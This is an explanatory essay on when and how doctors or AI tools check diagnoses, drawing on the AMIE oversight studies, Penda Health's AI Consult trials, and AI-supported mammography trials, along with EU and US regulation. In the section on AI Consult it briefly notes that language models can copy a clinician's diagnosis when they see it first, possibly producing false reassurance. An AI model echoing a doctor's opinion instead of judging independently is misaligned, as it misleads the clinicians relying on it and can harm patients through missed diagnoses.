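Out of 1,000 cases, the clinician gets 95 wrong and the AI gets 75 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15. The correlation between their errors is only 0.10, so even a weak correlation can double the number of shared errors when errors are rare. The AI is still right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, compared with about 88 if their errors were independent.

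Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example limit, rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. That would be very strict in practice. By their calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital choosing between checks would probably learn more by comparing how many of the first opinion's errors each one catches and how many false alarms it raises.

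An audit of unaided opinions also can't show how seeing the first diagnosis affects the reviewer. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning second reviewers to see the first diagnosis or have it hidden, then using follow-up to establish what the patients had. The difference between the two groups in how often both diagnoses were wrong in the same way would be the effect of seeing the first one. Any correlation between errors that remained in the hidden group would come from hard cases, shared training and missing evidence.

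A third group of reviewers could examine the patient themselves before reading the chart. If misses common to both checks fell substantially only in that group, the hospital would do better to pay for more examinations than to redesign its screens.

Researchers could test an AI checker by giving it each case in three separate sessions, once with no earlier diagnosis, once with a diagnosis from an unnamed source, and once with a diagnosis from the senior physician. Because the model would start afresh each time, they could compare its answers for the same patient, and the test would need far fewer patients than the trial with doctors.

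## Where clinics, screening programmes and regulators place the check

Clinics and screening programmes have had to decide where to put a check without waiting for trials like these. Their choices differ in what the checker sees first and what the checker can still change.

| Arrangement | What the checker works from | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE with later approval | The AI's note, diagnosis and draft message, beside the transcript of its chat with the patient | The diagnosis and plan, but new questions need a follow-up consultation |
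| AMIE before an appointment | The transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses | Nearly everything, because the doctor then sees the patient |
| AI Consult | The AI checks each part of the record as the clinician completes it | Anything the clinician has not yet done, usually with the patient still there |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists read the mammogram with the AI's marks on it | Whether to recall the woman for more tests |
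| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists read without the AI's result, and the AI reads separately | Whether to recall her, after a conference if the AI's score is high |

### Approval after the AI has taken the history

AMIE is an LLM-based Google system that interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that is not allowed to give patients a diagnosis or personal advice. It takes the history while a second AI agent screens each reply for advice. AMIE then writes a note with its diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads all this later and can edit it, send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

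Actors played 60 patients, each of whom consulted an early-career physician, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and AMIE. All three had to leave the diagnosis to an overseeing physician, who did not know whether an AI had written the note. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

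Judging by independent evaluators' ratings, the overseeing physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in four cases, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. An already good diagnosis is hard to improve, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may be regression towards the mean. But AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, so the edits could have improved more than four. The overseers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases.

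The trial had no group of overseers who read the transcript and recorded a diagnosis before seeing AMIE's, so it can't show whether the overseers were anchored by AMIE's diagnosis, knew less than AMIE, or were just unused to the task. Missing information was also hard to recover. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs listed by the case writers, more than either group of clinicians, though even a good doctor wouldn't be expected to ask about all of them. Overseers who noticed a gap could request another consultation, but they said in interviews that they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

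If AMIE had not asked the woman about her legs, the overseer would have had to think of the question and arrange for someone to ask her.

The clinical follow-up moved the doctor's check to an ordinary appointment. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, and a physician watched every chat live. The doctor who then saw each patient received the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses.

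The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, although they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointment, 88 had a final diagnosis that was on AMIE's list or very close to something on it, but it was first on the list for only 55. If AMIE had reported only its leading diagnosis, 43 patients would have arrived with the wrong one.

Even the 88 may be too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis depended on a clinician's judgement, and no test confirmed it. The doctor at the appointment may have read AMIE's list first, so some of the agreement could come from the AI's influence. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often the list helped or misled the doctor.

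In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned (27%), they said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Those patients still saw a doctor, so the check remained, whereas in an approval system a doctor who signs without reading removes it completely. The woman with the clot would not have been eligible for this study, because clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care.

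### The AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The clinician makes every decision, and a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews the record in the background whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the history, tests or diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician may open, and a red alert must be read before the clinician can continue.

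Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. These observations come from developing the tool, without a controlled comparison of timings.

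Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who had been randomly given the tool or not. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved it then rated a sample of the records for errors. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
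|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The largest reduction was in history-taking, where an early prompt should help most because the clinician can still ask the patient. However, the physicians rated records without seeing the patients, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the record more than the care. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained a diagnostic error. OpenAI also funded the study and helped analyse it.

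Putting the check at the right moment was not enough to make clinicians use it. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the figure fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool faster, coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The 6% reduction in diagnostic errors in the first month could be due to chance.

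Even when the tool's last response on the diagnosis was green, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% when it was red. The tool reads the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it, and LLMs can copy a doctor's opinion when they see it first. Korom and colleagues did not test whether this caused any of the false green responses.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups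 were spread unevenly across the clinics. The trial rules out a large benefit for these patients over two weeks, but a small benefit remains possible.

The tool again improved the records. The odds that experts would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the clinician had the tool. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups. Only 33 patients died or were admitted to hospital, so the trial provided little evidence about rare, dangerous misses.

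Clinicians in this trial seldom deferred to the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their own readings first were also reluctant to change them. When clinicians form their own judgement before seeing the AI's, the main risk may be that they ignore good advice.

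An early check can catch a problem while the patient is still in the room. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home, and she credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. This is a single case, so it can't show how often early checks catch such problems.

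### The AI decides how many radiologists look

Breast screening had a second check long before AI. The European standard is for two radiologists to read each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, while one reader is the norm in the United States.

The second reader's value depends partly on judging independently of the first. In the screening series described earlier, second readers who couldn't see the first decision found 12% of the cancers, with about six false alarms for each one. Hiding the first decision made recalls slightly more accurate in the English data, where Cooper and colleagues found that 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% when the reader was not.

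MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two readers examined each mammogram without AI.

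The final results count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They are a good test of any late check because they can reveal cancers that every reader missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report:

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
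|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, 82 against 93. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This shows that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the researchers' preset limit of 20%, but it does not show that it reduced interval cancers. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

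The rise in sensitivity needs some care. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives the cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers reproduces the sensitivities almost exactly:

With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some may have been slower-growing cancers caught a round early, which could help the woman, and some might never have harmed her. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these two kinds.

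MASAI also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks, because the AI-supported group had both. For most women, the AI's score meant one human reader instead of two, and that reader saw the AI's marks. This is a form of early framing, since a low score leads to less human scrutiny. In the comparison of model versions, the older one, apparently the version MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had a single reader. Many of them were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening, but a second radiologist might have seen some. A programme could estimate how many by sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second reader who doesn't know the score.

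In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. In the trial, one radiologist plus the AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. That arrangement saves one radiologist's reading for every woman and still gives two separate opinions. No trial has directly compared this arrangement with MASAI's, and the review advises against pooling the two trials' results because they were designed to answer different questions.

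### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes much diagnostic AI as high-risk, including systems that triage emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Besides the duty on automation bias mentioned earlier, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including by understanding their limits, interpreting their output, disregarding or reversing it, and stopping the system. Article 14 has no rule on whether a doctor should form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A hospital could probably comply even if the physician read the AI's diagnosis of "heart failure exacerbation" first, provided the physician could reject it.

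The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, but the Act has no such rule for diagnosis.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to emergency triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a hospital should confirm which date now applies to its tool.

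In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible when a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation without examining it properly. He suggests that clinicians should be required to document their agreement before a recommendation enters the record, and that software should make it easy to disagree. Both measures would make the decision easier to trace, but a doctor who documents his agreement after reading the label is still reviewing late.

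In the United States, a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that doesn't meet this condition can still be sold as a regulated device. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption.

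Independently reviewing the basis is also different from forming an independent opinion. As with the AI explanations discussed earlier, the senior physician could confirm every stated reason and still not learn what nobody had examined.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the exemption, revised its guidance in January 2026 to say that it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. When a breathless patient has just arrived, the clinician does not yet know whether only one diagnosis is appropriate. Neither the law nor the guidance specifies when a hospital's clinicians should review the software's recommendation.

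European breast screening guidelines make no recommendation on whether the second reader should see the first reader's decision, and British reporting systems let second readers choose to see it. A programme can therefore provide the standard two readings without getting two independent opinions.

### The case for approving late

Late approval saves doctors' time. Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, though this figure is uncertain because it compares two separate studies with actors. Earlier checks can take much more of clinicians' time. The Boston study needed a physician to watch every chat and another clinician to see the patient. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan Health, where a general practitioner must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the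 conversation. This catches problems sooner, but only if a doctor is available at the time.

A doctor who reviews cases later and remotely could also reach patients who would otherwise see none. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. If the alternative is no doctor, it makes little sense to reject late approval because an early examination by a doctor would be better. AI Consult offers an alternative to remote approval by supporting the clinician already in the room, and it costs about four US cents per patient.

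Richer countries have staff shortages too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes understaffed German programmes in which radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. A 44% cut in reading could let such a programme screen more women or spend more time on difficult images.

Approval also makes a licensed professional accountable before a diagnosis reaches the patient. Vedadi and colleagues modelled their system on existing practice, in which physicians oversee nurse practitioners and may have to co-sign prescriptions, tests and referrals. The patient has a named doctor to question, and the hospital has a decision it can audit. This accountability is worth having even if the doctor's edits seldom improve the diagnosis, but it is fair to the doctor only if they have enough time and information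 to disagree.

Late review works well for errors the reviewer can see on the page. AMIE invented or misreported details in 12.5% of its notes, a rate similar to or lower than the clinicians'. In one case it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The overseer could check the note against the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected such errors. The overseers' edits also improved the follow-up advice and often added instructions to seek more urgent care.

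A hospital can make more errors visible by giving the reviewer the original material along with the AI's account of it. For a mammogram, that means the image, which a second radiologist can read afresh. For the woman, it would mean her answers, her test results and a list of what nobody had examined. The list is most useful while she is still in the hospital.
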